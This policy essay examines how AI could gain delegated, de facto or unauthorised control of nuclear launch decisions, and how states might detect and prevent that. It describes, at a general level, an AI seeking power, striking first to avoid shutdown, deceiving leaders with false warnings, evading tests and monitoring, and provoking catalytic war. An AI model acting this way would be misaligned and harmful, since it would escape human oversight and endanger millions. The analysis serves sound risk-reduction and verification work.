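An AI could meet the first condition without hating people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that training rewards an AI for doing what its developers want but leaves its reasons largely unknown, so it might have learned a goal that nobody intended. Power would help with almost any goal, so an AI might break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. It might also strike first if it expected people to shut it down. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

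An AI that planned ahead would also have a strong reason not to launch. Nuclear war would destroy many of the power stations and data centres the AI ran on, and kill the people who maintained them. Such an AI might want the ability to launch as a threat, but would lose heavily by using it. An AI that failed to foresee the consequences of its actions would not be held back by this reason. An agent told to win a military exercise, for example, might treat a real system as part of the exercise.

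Nuclear networks are generally separate from the internet, which makes it hard to find a way in. But people still have to bring in updates, spare parts and data. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It showed that isolation can fail even at a site that expects sabotage, although most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, whose governments have large resources.

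For the third condition, an AI can't turn a key in an underground launch centre, so it would need crews to do it. The crews can check little more than whether an order is authentic, so valid codes would give an AI most of what it needs to get them to launch. It would need to succeed in only one of the nine nuclear states. Much less is public about safeguards outside the United States, and the weakest of those could matter more than the American ones.

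How long an AI would need to stay hidden depends on what it was doing. An AI studying a launch network from the inside might have to avoid notice for months. A false warning of a missile attack would have to go undetected only until the president had to decide, although the ground radars might contradict it before then.

An AI skilled enough to break into a network is probably also good at stealing codes and hiding its tracks, which makes these barriers weaker together than if they failed independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with a dangerous objective has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting each of the other three conditions. If the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all three is 1 in 1,000. If success at the first step raises its chance at each of the other two to 1 in 2, its chance of meeting all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40. Keys and isolated equipment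 are valuable because skill with software does much less to defeat them.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that any barrier would hold against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They compare people trying to control it to small children trying to control an adult. The comparison is persuasive for software barriers. But if a launch requires a physical key that only a person holds, that person can still delay the AI, although it could probably persuade them to hand the key over.

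### Deceiving people instead of taking over launchers

An AI that deceived the people in charge would not need the codes or access to the launch network, because the president would authorize the launch and the crews would turn the keys. It would need access only to the information that people use to make decisions.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. One said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Several feared that an attacker could use false information to shape what a president believed before or during a crisis. This might prompt a mistaken retaliation, or make the president doubt a real warning or the readiness and loyalty of American forces. Others mentioned faked audio or video of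 trusted people, and briefings that a language model had written so well that a president would assume experts had checked them. The chatbot's report on the Chinese ship shows that the last worry is realistic, at least below the level of the president.

People who work in nuclear forces are also targets. Shaw and colleagues describe a meteorologist whom Strategic Air Command posted to Montana in 1969. He seldom carried more than $10 and placed at most one catalogue order a year, so foreign spies could learn little about him. His successors carry smartphones, and data brokers sell information about their habits. Software can use such data to find people with nuclear duties and send each of them messages designed to distract, frighten or mislead. The military screens these people for poor judgement and for secrets that would expose them to blackmail. But Shaw and colleagues point out that,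 in relying on this screening, the military assumes an enemy cannot make a reliable person less reliable.

Machines are becoming good at the persuasion this would take. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, whose title states its finding. Yet changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting a launch officer, with a colleague sitting beside him, to break rules he has practised for years. The interviews that Shaw and colleagues report are also limited evidence, because they give a range of opinions about what an adversary might do, and nobody tested whether the methods would work on real crews or leaders.

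Deception also faces barriers. Soft disinformation can make leaders expect the worst, but it cannot make missiles appear on a warning screen. Hard disinformation might, but it would have to fool two kinds of sensor or the software that combines them, and officers can still telephone the radar sites. People caught the past false alarms, but nobody was trying to fool them. An intelligent deceiver could avoid the clues that showed those alarms were false, such as a missile count that kept changing. It could also wait for a crisis, when officers would find an attack easier to believe.

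On balance, deceiving people would be easier for an AI than taking over launchers, because officials already act on reports whose origin they have not checked. Deception that works slowly may be the more serious kind, because a leader persuaded over several weeks that war is unavoidable might use nuclear weapons first, without any false alarm.

More time to respond would make deception harder, because people would have longer to discover a lie. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. One panellist argued that delay in responding can calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels move slowly.

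### Provoking a war between others

An AI would not need its own motive if a person supplied one. In a "catalytic" nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into such a war. No catalytic war has happened, but *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that one is becoming more plausible.

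Johnson begins with a case from 2016. The website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel should remember Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. One false article had drawn a veiled nuclear threat from a minister, without any use of AI. But the threat was only a tweet, and a public denial ended the matter. The two countries were not in a crisis, and nobody had prepared a second piece of false evidence to counter the denial.

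AI could help to supply that second piece, and many more. Johnson worries that leaders facing a flood of information will fall back on fast, intuitive judgements. He also considers a third party using AI to attack early-warning satellites and radars. In 2021 he thought this was probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expected AI to make it easier. AI has since become much better at finding flaws in software, which supports his expectation. It is less help with the specialised knowledge of warning systems that such a group would need.

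The term "catalytic" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and is itself unchanged. A country that provoked a large nuclear war between two others would be harmed, since fallout and famine would cross its borders, so this is a poor strategy for most governments. It might still appeal to a group that wanted destruction, or to a government that expected the war to stay small and far away. An AI with a faulty objective could also provoke such a war, and the two countries would probably blame each other first.

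### Official findings on nuclear cyber security

Most of the public evidence on the cyber security of American nuclear weapons concerns the warheads and the factories that make them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for both. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked the agency against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. NNSA had fully adopted four of the six in its ordinary computer systems, which include those for weapons design, but none for factory equipment. It had acted on most of them for computers inside the weapons or in contact with them, but it had no strategy for managing the risks. Three of its seven main contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cyber security.

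The agency has improved since then, though in 2023 GAO still found it in the "early stages" of dealing with threats to factory equipment and weapons at the system level, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats*. GAO has since marked all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented, and a primer from NNSA (2026) describes a broader strategy for both areas. These findings concern how well the agency manages risk and do not establish that an intruder, human or AI, could ever have armed or launched a weapon.

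Less is public about the launch path itself. In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General announced its *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), a review of how well the Pentagon was reducing cyber risks in its "high-risk" NC3 systems. An audit is a sign of concern but not evidence of a weakness, and no results are public. The same office had already completed its *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which examined whether the Pentagon could keep control of its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack. The public can read only a notice that the report is classified. Outsiders therefore have little basis for feeling sure that these systems are secure or that they are not.

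### How 2025 and 2026 changed the picture

Modernising the equipment used for nuclear command could open new paths into it. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* puts the cost of modernising American nuclear command at about $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, with digital technology replacing equipment from the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists says that proposals to use commercial systems in the new network raise questions about reliability standards. Even a well-made commercial product can be riskier here, because attackers can buy a copy and study it.

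AI is also making software flaws easier to find. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the defence of the Pentagon's networks, said that decades of delayed maintenance had left them in "potential peril" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). He called the ways an adversary could use AI agents "mind-boggling" in their complexity. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026) reports that he blamed AI for a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities, in networks that had gone nearly 30 years without major upgrades. Many of those flaws had presumably existed for years before they were found.

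Stanton was speaking about the Pentagon's networks in general, and nuclear command may be better protected. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) concerns an Air Force cloud system that holds applications for command and control, logistics and personnel data. Nothing public connects the breach to nuclear weapons, but it is still relevant to deception because stolen personnel records could help an attacker identify people who work with nuclear weapons.

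Defenders can use the same AI tools, and the Federation lists the search for software flaws among the uses of AI that could reduce nuclear risk. In principle, defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own code before anyone else sees it. But they also have to repair the flaws they find. A company can often update an application within days, while a change to a nuclear system needs careful testing because a faulty repair might block a genuine order. As long as AI speeds up discovery more than repair, the list of known but unrepaired flaws will grow.

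AI models have become harder to check. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in use. The researchers also point to AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of a reward, citing, among other evidence, investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved agents from OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. This is a long way from a nuclear launch, but those systems broke rules without anyone having to give them a hostile goal, so a faulty objective is more than a theoretical worry.

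Independent testing has weakened as the need for it has grown. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing. The office was overseeing 173 weapons programmes in May 2025 and then removed 90 of them from its list. Some had merged or ended, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. The article does not establish that any of the 90 were nuclear command systems.

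### Which conditions hold now

The first condition already holds in part. AI agents sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend, although there is no public evidence that one has sought nuclear weapons. Some people have probably always wanted to start wars between others, and many of them now have access to capable models.

An AI can already reach the public information that leaders and their staff read, and some military networks appear vulnerable. There is no public evidence of a path into an American launch network, and there is too little information to judge the other nuclear states. New digital equipment could create such a path, especially if engineers connect it to other networks for convenience.

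The third condition is the furthest from being met, and better software alone will not change that while people hold the keys. It could be met if a government replaced the crews with automatic equipment, even if the government intended a person to keep the final decision. An intruder would then have to get past only software to reach the missile.

An AI could already stay hidden for a few minutes or hours. The chatbot's error about the Chinese ship went unnoticed until just before the boarding, even though nobody was trying to hide it. Staying hidden inside a well-guarded network for months is much harder, but it will become easier if models keep getting better at recognising when someone is watching them.

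Governments have the most influence over the second and third conditions, because they decide what to connect to nuclear networks and whether people keep the keys. They have less influence over what goals an AI acquires, since private companies build the most capable models. Governments also decide how long a deception would have to last. If a country launches on warning, an attacker might need to fool it for only a few minutes. A false picture on a screen would not be enough to trigger retaliation from a country that waits for a nuclear explosion first.

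## How could anyone tell that control was passing to a machine?

A government knows when it has given a machine the power to launch, but it may not know that its officers have stopped checking the machine's warnings or that an AI system has gained access to its networks. A rival government has less evidence in every case, because it has only what its intelligence agencies can find out and what the other side chooses to show.

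### What a fail-safe review examines

States can look for these changes in a fail-safe review, an independent, periodic search of their nuclear systems for ways a weapon could go off by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair a committee on nuclear command and control. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review*, the government later made improvements the committee had identified but held no similar review for three decades.

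In the defence act for the 2022 fiscal year, Congress told the defence secretary to set up an independent committee on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The Biden administration took this to include command systems and the network that warns of an attack. The aim was to find safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. The fact sheet describes this mandate but gives no findings. It mentions cyber threats as a new danger but not AI. Congress passed the act in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared.

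In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed state. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that earlier reviewers relied on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central to decisions.

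The faulty chip of 1980 suggests that the first assumption was never quite safe. Engineers could find and replace that chip, but they may be unable to find the part of a learned model that produced a false warning. Testing has also become harder, because a model retrained on new data is in effect a new system, and last year's results may not apply to it. The assumption about human judgement matters most for how a review works. A reviewer who follows the launch sequence on paper will find a person at every decision even if the officers have begun to approve whatever the software reports, so the reviewer has to watch the officers at work to notice that change.

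Few people are qualified to judge whether control is passing to a machine. Participants in a 2026 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists said that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. A review panel would need experts in both AI and nuclear operations, and many of the AI specialists work for private companies and would need security clearances.

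### Measuring drift in a warning centre

Agahi describes semi-automated early warning, in which people still interpret what the machines detect. The Pentagon could use this as a baseline for measuring drift towards de facto machine control.

The most obvious measure is how often officers reject the machine's output, but a low rate is ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two crews each reject 20 of 1,000 assessments. The first crew caught all 20 of its software's errors, while the second caught only 20 of 100. A falling rate could therefore mean that the software has improved or that the crew has stopped checking its output.

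Examiners could tell these explanations apart by planting a known number of false alarms in exercises. Out of 20 planted alarms, the first crew should catch about 20 and the second about four. But a crew that misses 14 per cent of false alarms still has a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews miss fewer than 1 in 100, crews would have to catch about 300 planted alarms without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent. Commanders would probably have to pool results from many crews over several years, and the software might change in the meantime.

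Airports already test screeners this way, with software that adds images of guns and bombs to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A nuclear warning centre can't safely do the same on live displays, as the 1979 alarm showed. Its crews will therefore usually know that they are in an exercise and will be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI with its operators in conditions close to real use, such as when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. This would make the results more realistic, though the crews would still know they were being tested.

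Commanders can measure how long officers spend on each alert on ordinary days. If that time has fallen from two minutes to ten seconds, officers are no longer telephoning the radar sites. A shorter average can mislead, since good software should make clear cases quicker. It is a worse sign if officers spend no longer on doubtful alerts than on clear ones.

Reviewers should also check whether officers can see sensor data that the AI model has not processed, and how often they look at it. If the logs show that nobody has opened the direct radar feed for months, the crew is relying on the model, whatever the manual requires.

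Some of the most important software changes may look too minor to review. A contractor might retrain a model, or an administrator might lower the confidence score at which an alert appears on screen. Commanders might set a tool to pass alerts on automatically, when previously an analyst had to approve each one. The Pentagon has already requested this option for its new threat-assessment software. The Federation's roundtable warned of this kind of "function creep". A review should therefore count the changes that reached warning systems without independent approval. Any such change could also make earlier exercise results out of date, because examiners tested the crews with a different version of the software.

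Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that the risk of unauthorised control depends on how few points in a command network control a decisive share of the force. By default, that number falls each time software replaces a person, because people can question or refuse an order. Reviewers could count how many people and systems an intruder would have to compromise to cause a launch, and check whether each modernisation project lowers the count. Signs of an actual intrusion, such as orders that fail authentication or unexplained connections to a warning computer, would come much later.

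Torges expects militaries to willingly guard against hackers and disloyal machines, because doing so preserves the commander's control. A machine gaining de facto control may get less attention, since everyone keeps their formal authority and the work gets faster.

### Why a rival can count missiles but not software

A rival can't run any of these tests. It can photograph silos and bombers from space, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on each side's own monitoring of this kind. Later treaties added inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could distinguish between types of missile by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that independent experts can check such physical measurements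 against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent, because the methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

A silo looks the same from space whether a person or a program sends the launch order. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) makes a similar point about armed drones, on which autonomy may be just a setting. Inspecting the software would not solve the problem for long. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) notes that even if inspectors read a weapon's control program and found nothing wrong, its owner could quickly upload a different version after they left.

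Few governments would allow such an inspection anyway. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. An essay in War on the Rocks applies their work to AI. The problem is especially serious for launch software, because an inspector who learned how the system authorises an order might also learn how to forge or block one.

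In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to change a computer setting so that their long-range missiles were no longer aimed at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations a little, but military planners couldn't rely on it.

Governments that wanted to verify human control would also have to agree on what it means. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. One government may mean a person in the loop, and another a person on the loop. They also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for command systems, while the American definition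 covers the whole network.

### What outsiders could see of Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, is the best case for judging what a rival can learn. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test of its command rocket, but the flight would have looked the same whether an officer or a sensor had triggered the launch. Insiders have since given several conflicting accounts, and more than 40 years after the test, outsiders still cannot be certain that a launch always required a person to act.

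Perimeter was an unusually hard case because Moscow kept it secret, and American agencies may have known more than they published. A government that wanted to prove its restraint could offer more evidence. A bluff about having automated launch would be as hard to expose as a false denial, though Schwartz and Horowitz expect a leader caught bluffing to be less believable the next time. They think compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify.

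### What a rival can still observe

Kallenborn suggests looking at what a military needs to use an autonomous weapon, including doctrine, training, staff and facilities. He was writing about conventional weapons, but a state that automated nuclear launch would also have to rewrite manuals, retrain crews and buy equipment.

Published doctrine is useful as evidence mainly when it is alarming. North Korea's 2022 law on "automatic" retaliation gave other countries a reason to investigate, even though it did not mention a machine. Reassuring doctrine is much weaker evidence, because a government that planned to hand control to a machine in secret would leave its doctrine unchanged.

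Procurement could give an early sign, because a state has to buy equipment before it can use it. A contract for machinery to replace the officers who turn launch keys would be hard to explain any other way, but a contract for faster warning software would be weak evidence, because the same software could serve a president or an automatic launcher. Crew numbers, which no nuclear treaty appears to have counted, would probably change later, when the new system entered service. Satellites might show that shifts had stopped arriving at a launch centre that was still operating, but a government could keep its crews in place to watch the machine.

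A rival watching exercises can look for reactions that are too fast for people, which Altmann and Kallenborn both treat as a possible sign of autonomy in conventional weapons. Speed is a weaker sign for missiles, because the Soviet system could send an order in 13 seconds with people in charge. To measure the time between the simulated warning and the order, a rival would also have to intercept both. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other of test launches of long-range missiles. The notices give the time and place, but not who or what sends the launch order.

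Several nuclear states have declared that people will keep control of launch decisions. But Kimball (2026) writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that they have not held sustained talks about how each will put this into practice. He wants them to give a standing group of experts regular reports on the AI tools in their command systems and the measures they have taken to reduce the risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for independent audits. Like a declaration, a report can be false, but it contains more details that an intelligence agency could disprove.

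Relying on promises would not be unusual. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and warned that such agreements do nothing to slow a collapse once trust deteriorates.

A state could also invite foreign officers to watch a crew handle a practice launch order. The closest precedent dates from the weeks around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would misread the date. Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch missile-warning data, so that both sides could recognise a false alarm. Neither side demonstrated how it would order a launch. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never did.

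### Proving that a person gave the order

Altmann and Mark Gubrud have proposed a way to prove after an attack that a person ordered it. They designed it for remotely operated conventional weapons, such as armed drones:

1. The control station stores what the operator saw, the commands, the names of the operator and the commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon keeps its own record.
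2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone had changed even one bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. The station and the weapon store the hashes with the times, and the station immediately sends its hash to the weapon. The station's time must be earlier than the weapon's, since the command has to come before the attack.
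4. Inspectors from an international body collect the hashes but not the records.
5. Months later, when the records are no longer useful to an enemy, the inspectors ask to see some of them. They compute the hashes again and compare.

The state keeps its secrets during the war, but inspectors would notice if it changed the records afterwards. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann would combine the records with routine inspections and national intelligence. The method is only a proposal, and Altmann says it needs development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

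After a real nuclear attack, this proof would come too late. A state could instead keep sealed records of practice orders and missile tests and let its rival choose at random which ones to open. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a related technique for declaring warheads. By extension, a state might deposit a hash of its launch software so that inspectors could check later whether the program had changed. But they could not learn from the hash what the program did, and every legitimate update would also change the hash.

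A hundred genuine records would prove only that a person authorised those hundred orders, not that every order needs a person. The state might have a second, automatic path that it never uses in practice. Perimeter was a second path, built alongside the normal chain of command. The video shows that an officer pressed the button, but not whether the officer had any independent reason to believe the warning. Launch codes don't solve either problem, because an AI could steal one.

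### Early, late and useless signs

In the table, "early" means a sign could appear while a government still had time to change course, and "late" means it would appear once the machine had control or was close to it.

| Sign | Who could see it | Type of control | Value | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews miss planted false alarms | The state | De facto | Early | No published results for AI warnings |
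| Officers approve even doubtful alerts quickly | The state | De facto | Early | No published results |
| Officers stop opening direct sensor data | The state | De facto | Early | No published results |
| Rejection rate falls | The state | De facto | Useless without planted errors | No published results |
| Software changes escape review | The state | De facto or unauthorised | Early | Could be part of a fail-safe review |
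| An intruder would have to compromise fewer people | The state | Unauthorised | Early | Could be part of a fail-safe review |
| Orders fail authentication | The state | Unauthorised | Late | Yes, crews check every order |
| Contracts for automatic launch equipment | A rival | Delegated | Early, if not secret | Yes, through ordinary intelligence work |
| Doctrine promises automatic retaliation | A rival | Delegated | Early, but ambiguous | Yes, states read each other's doctrine |
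| Crews leave launch centres | A rival | Delegated | Late | Not in any known nuclear treaty |
| Orders in exercises come too fast for people | A rival | Delegated | Late | Launch notices exist but do not cover this |
| General declaration of human control | A rival | Delegated | Useless as proof | Yes |
| Demonstration of a human launch procedure | A rival | Delegated | Useless as proof that no automatic path exists | Only shared warning, around New Year 2000 |
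| Sealed records of practice orders | A rival | Delegated | Useless as proof that no automatic path exists | No |

A rival has almost no way to tell whether a machine has de facto control, because a crew that checks its warnings looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. Governments are unlikely to share their crews' test scores, which would show an enemy how easily the crews could be fooled. They could more safely exchange their testing methods, such as how often they plant false alarms and who reviews software changes. This would give each side some reason to think the other was looking for the problem, though it would not prove that the crews were good.

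Governments should treat early signs of delegated control as reasons to ask questions, because a government that misread a rival's warning-software contract as proof of delegated control might automate its own forces in response.

Rivals have most reason to help each other when control is unauthorised, since neither wants a machine to start a war between them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. China is not a party to that agreement.

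## What would keep launch decisions in human hands?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly stated that people will control nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. Israel and North Korea have made no known pledge of this kind. These pledges are political statements that no court or inspector can enforce. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

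### What each state has promised

Some pledges cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information used to make it, which is where AI would first gain control in practice. The Arms Control Association has collected the wording of these pledges.

| Who and when | What they said | Covers the decision? | Covers the information behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes | Yes |
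| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Only its execution | No |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility" and keep relevant weapons under control | Yes, in general terms | No |
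| India, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Only through a 2024 summit document it endorsed |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Yes, by implication | Unclear |

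The American and Russian statements of 2026 come from national reports to a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Russia commits to human control in its report, so the claim analysts have often made, that it has no such commitment, is out of date. But the Russian wording is vague and would probably permit Perimeter, as long as officers still make the last decision.

The American wording has also changed. In 2022 the three Western governments promised human involvement in every critical action. In the 2026 text, the United States promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but no longer mentions each action, so one officer somewhere in the process might be enough to keep the promise. This may be only a difference in drafting. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" is little help, because it describes an operator authorising an attack on specific targets, and an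 officer who reads an AI's assessment of a radar track is not authorising an attack.

### Laws, votes and talks

In section 1638, Congress stated a policy that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards. The section also mentions the validation of messages from commanders, which is relevant to unauthorised control, but it sets no penalty. A stricter 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, would have denied federal money for launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Nazir and Imtiaz found that American AI policy concentrates on winning the AI race and does not specify how its rules apply to nuclear command.

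In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted that December, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any AI in it. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry those policies out. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

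No nuclear-weapon state voted for the General Assembly resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia were among the opponents. A state could oppose the resolution and still support human control, because the text treats human control as a temporary measure until all nuclear weapons are gone. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but this one put the subject on the agenda for 2026. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, quotes Mexico's foreign minister in November on a Mexican-led initiative to ensure that people always make decisions on using weapons of mass destruction.

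Other negotiations in 2026 achieved little. The NPT conference ended in May without an agreed document, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The national reports therefore remain separate statements. In November, UN talks on autonomous weapons in general ended with an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from arms producers including the United States and Russia. At a meeting on 4 December, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the meeting, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

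When President Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. The Chinese account of the meeting included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which is about AI in general rather than nuclear weapons specifically. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to reduce misunderstanding. Neither includes verification or enforcement.

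### What "human in the loop" rules out

A government that keeps this promise cannot let a machine decide whether to launch. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States would break the promise, although a government might argue that the president controlled the decision by choosing the response in advance. The pledges would be clearer if they required a person to decide after the warning arrives.

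De facto control is harder to exclude because a person stays in the loop. In the case of the Chinese ship, people took part in every step between the chatbot's answer and the planned boarding. Even the 2022 wording, which requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a decision, might have permitted the same process in a nuclear crisis, because an analyst who copies a machine's answer is still involved.

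A pledge doesn't directly prevent unauthorised control, because it binds the government, not an intruder in its network. It might encourage officials to fund better security, but it doesn't specify which measures to fund.

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches also leave a gap outside nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warned that autonomous conventional weapons and AI decision tools both create new paths to nuclear escalation that the main diplomatic efforts do not address. For example, an autonomous drone might destroy a radar that a country uses for nuclear warning. That country's president could then personally order a nuclear strike without breaking any of these pledges.

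### The case for a loose promise

Governments are willing to make a simple promise to keep launch decisions in human hands. Three states adopted the principle in 2022, China joined a statement with the United States in 2024, and Russia and India issued theirs in 2026. The UN resolution went further and won no support from the nuclear-weapon states. Russia had also objected in 2024 to including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia might not have joined a pledge precise enough to satisfy most arms control experts.

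The promise can also be useful inside a government. An officer asked to build an automatic launcher can cite the promise as a reason to object, and a president who wanted one would have to break a public commitment. This could matter most in peacetime, when engineers would have to design the system and nobody would be desperate enough to use it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate launch decisions to machines. If so, these pledges may achieve less than they appear to, because states have promised not to do something they did not want to do anyway. The article also argues that AI raises the risk of war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. War on the Rocks similarly warns that ruling out a machine takeover does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

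A government may someday delegate launch decisions to a machine, since Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger and a government losing a war might be tempted to build one. The pledge to keep these decisions in human hands is therefore worth having, especially as it requires so little of governments. But preventing delegation would depend mostly on other safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

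### Keeping AI away from launch systems

The table compares the main options, assuming that a government actually carries them out.

| Measure | Delegated control | De facto control | Unauthorised control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI from launch and code systems | Harder to set up | No effect | Blocks the direct path | Slower updates and repairs |
| Independent sensors and software | No effect | Strong protection | Protects against false warnings | Duplicate systems |
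| Ban AI from named tasks | Blocks it if the wording is right | Depends on the tasks | Little effect | Lost benefits |
| End launch on warning | Removes one motive | Strong protection | Protects against false warnings | Silo missiles may be lost |
| Communications that survive an attack | Removes one motive | Gives people more time | Gives people more time | Money |
| Crisis hotlines | No effect | Some help | Helps after an incident | Depends on the rival answering |
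| Software firebreaks | Can enforce a ban | Little effect | Strong if well tested | Could block a genuine order |

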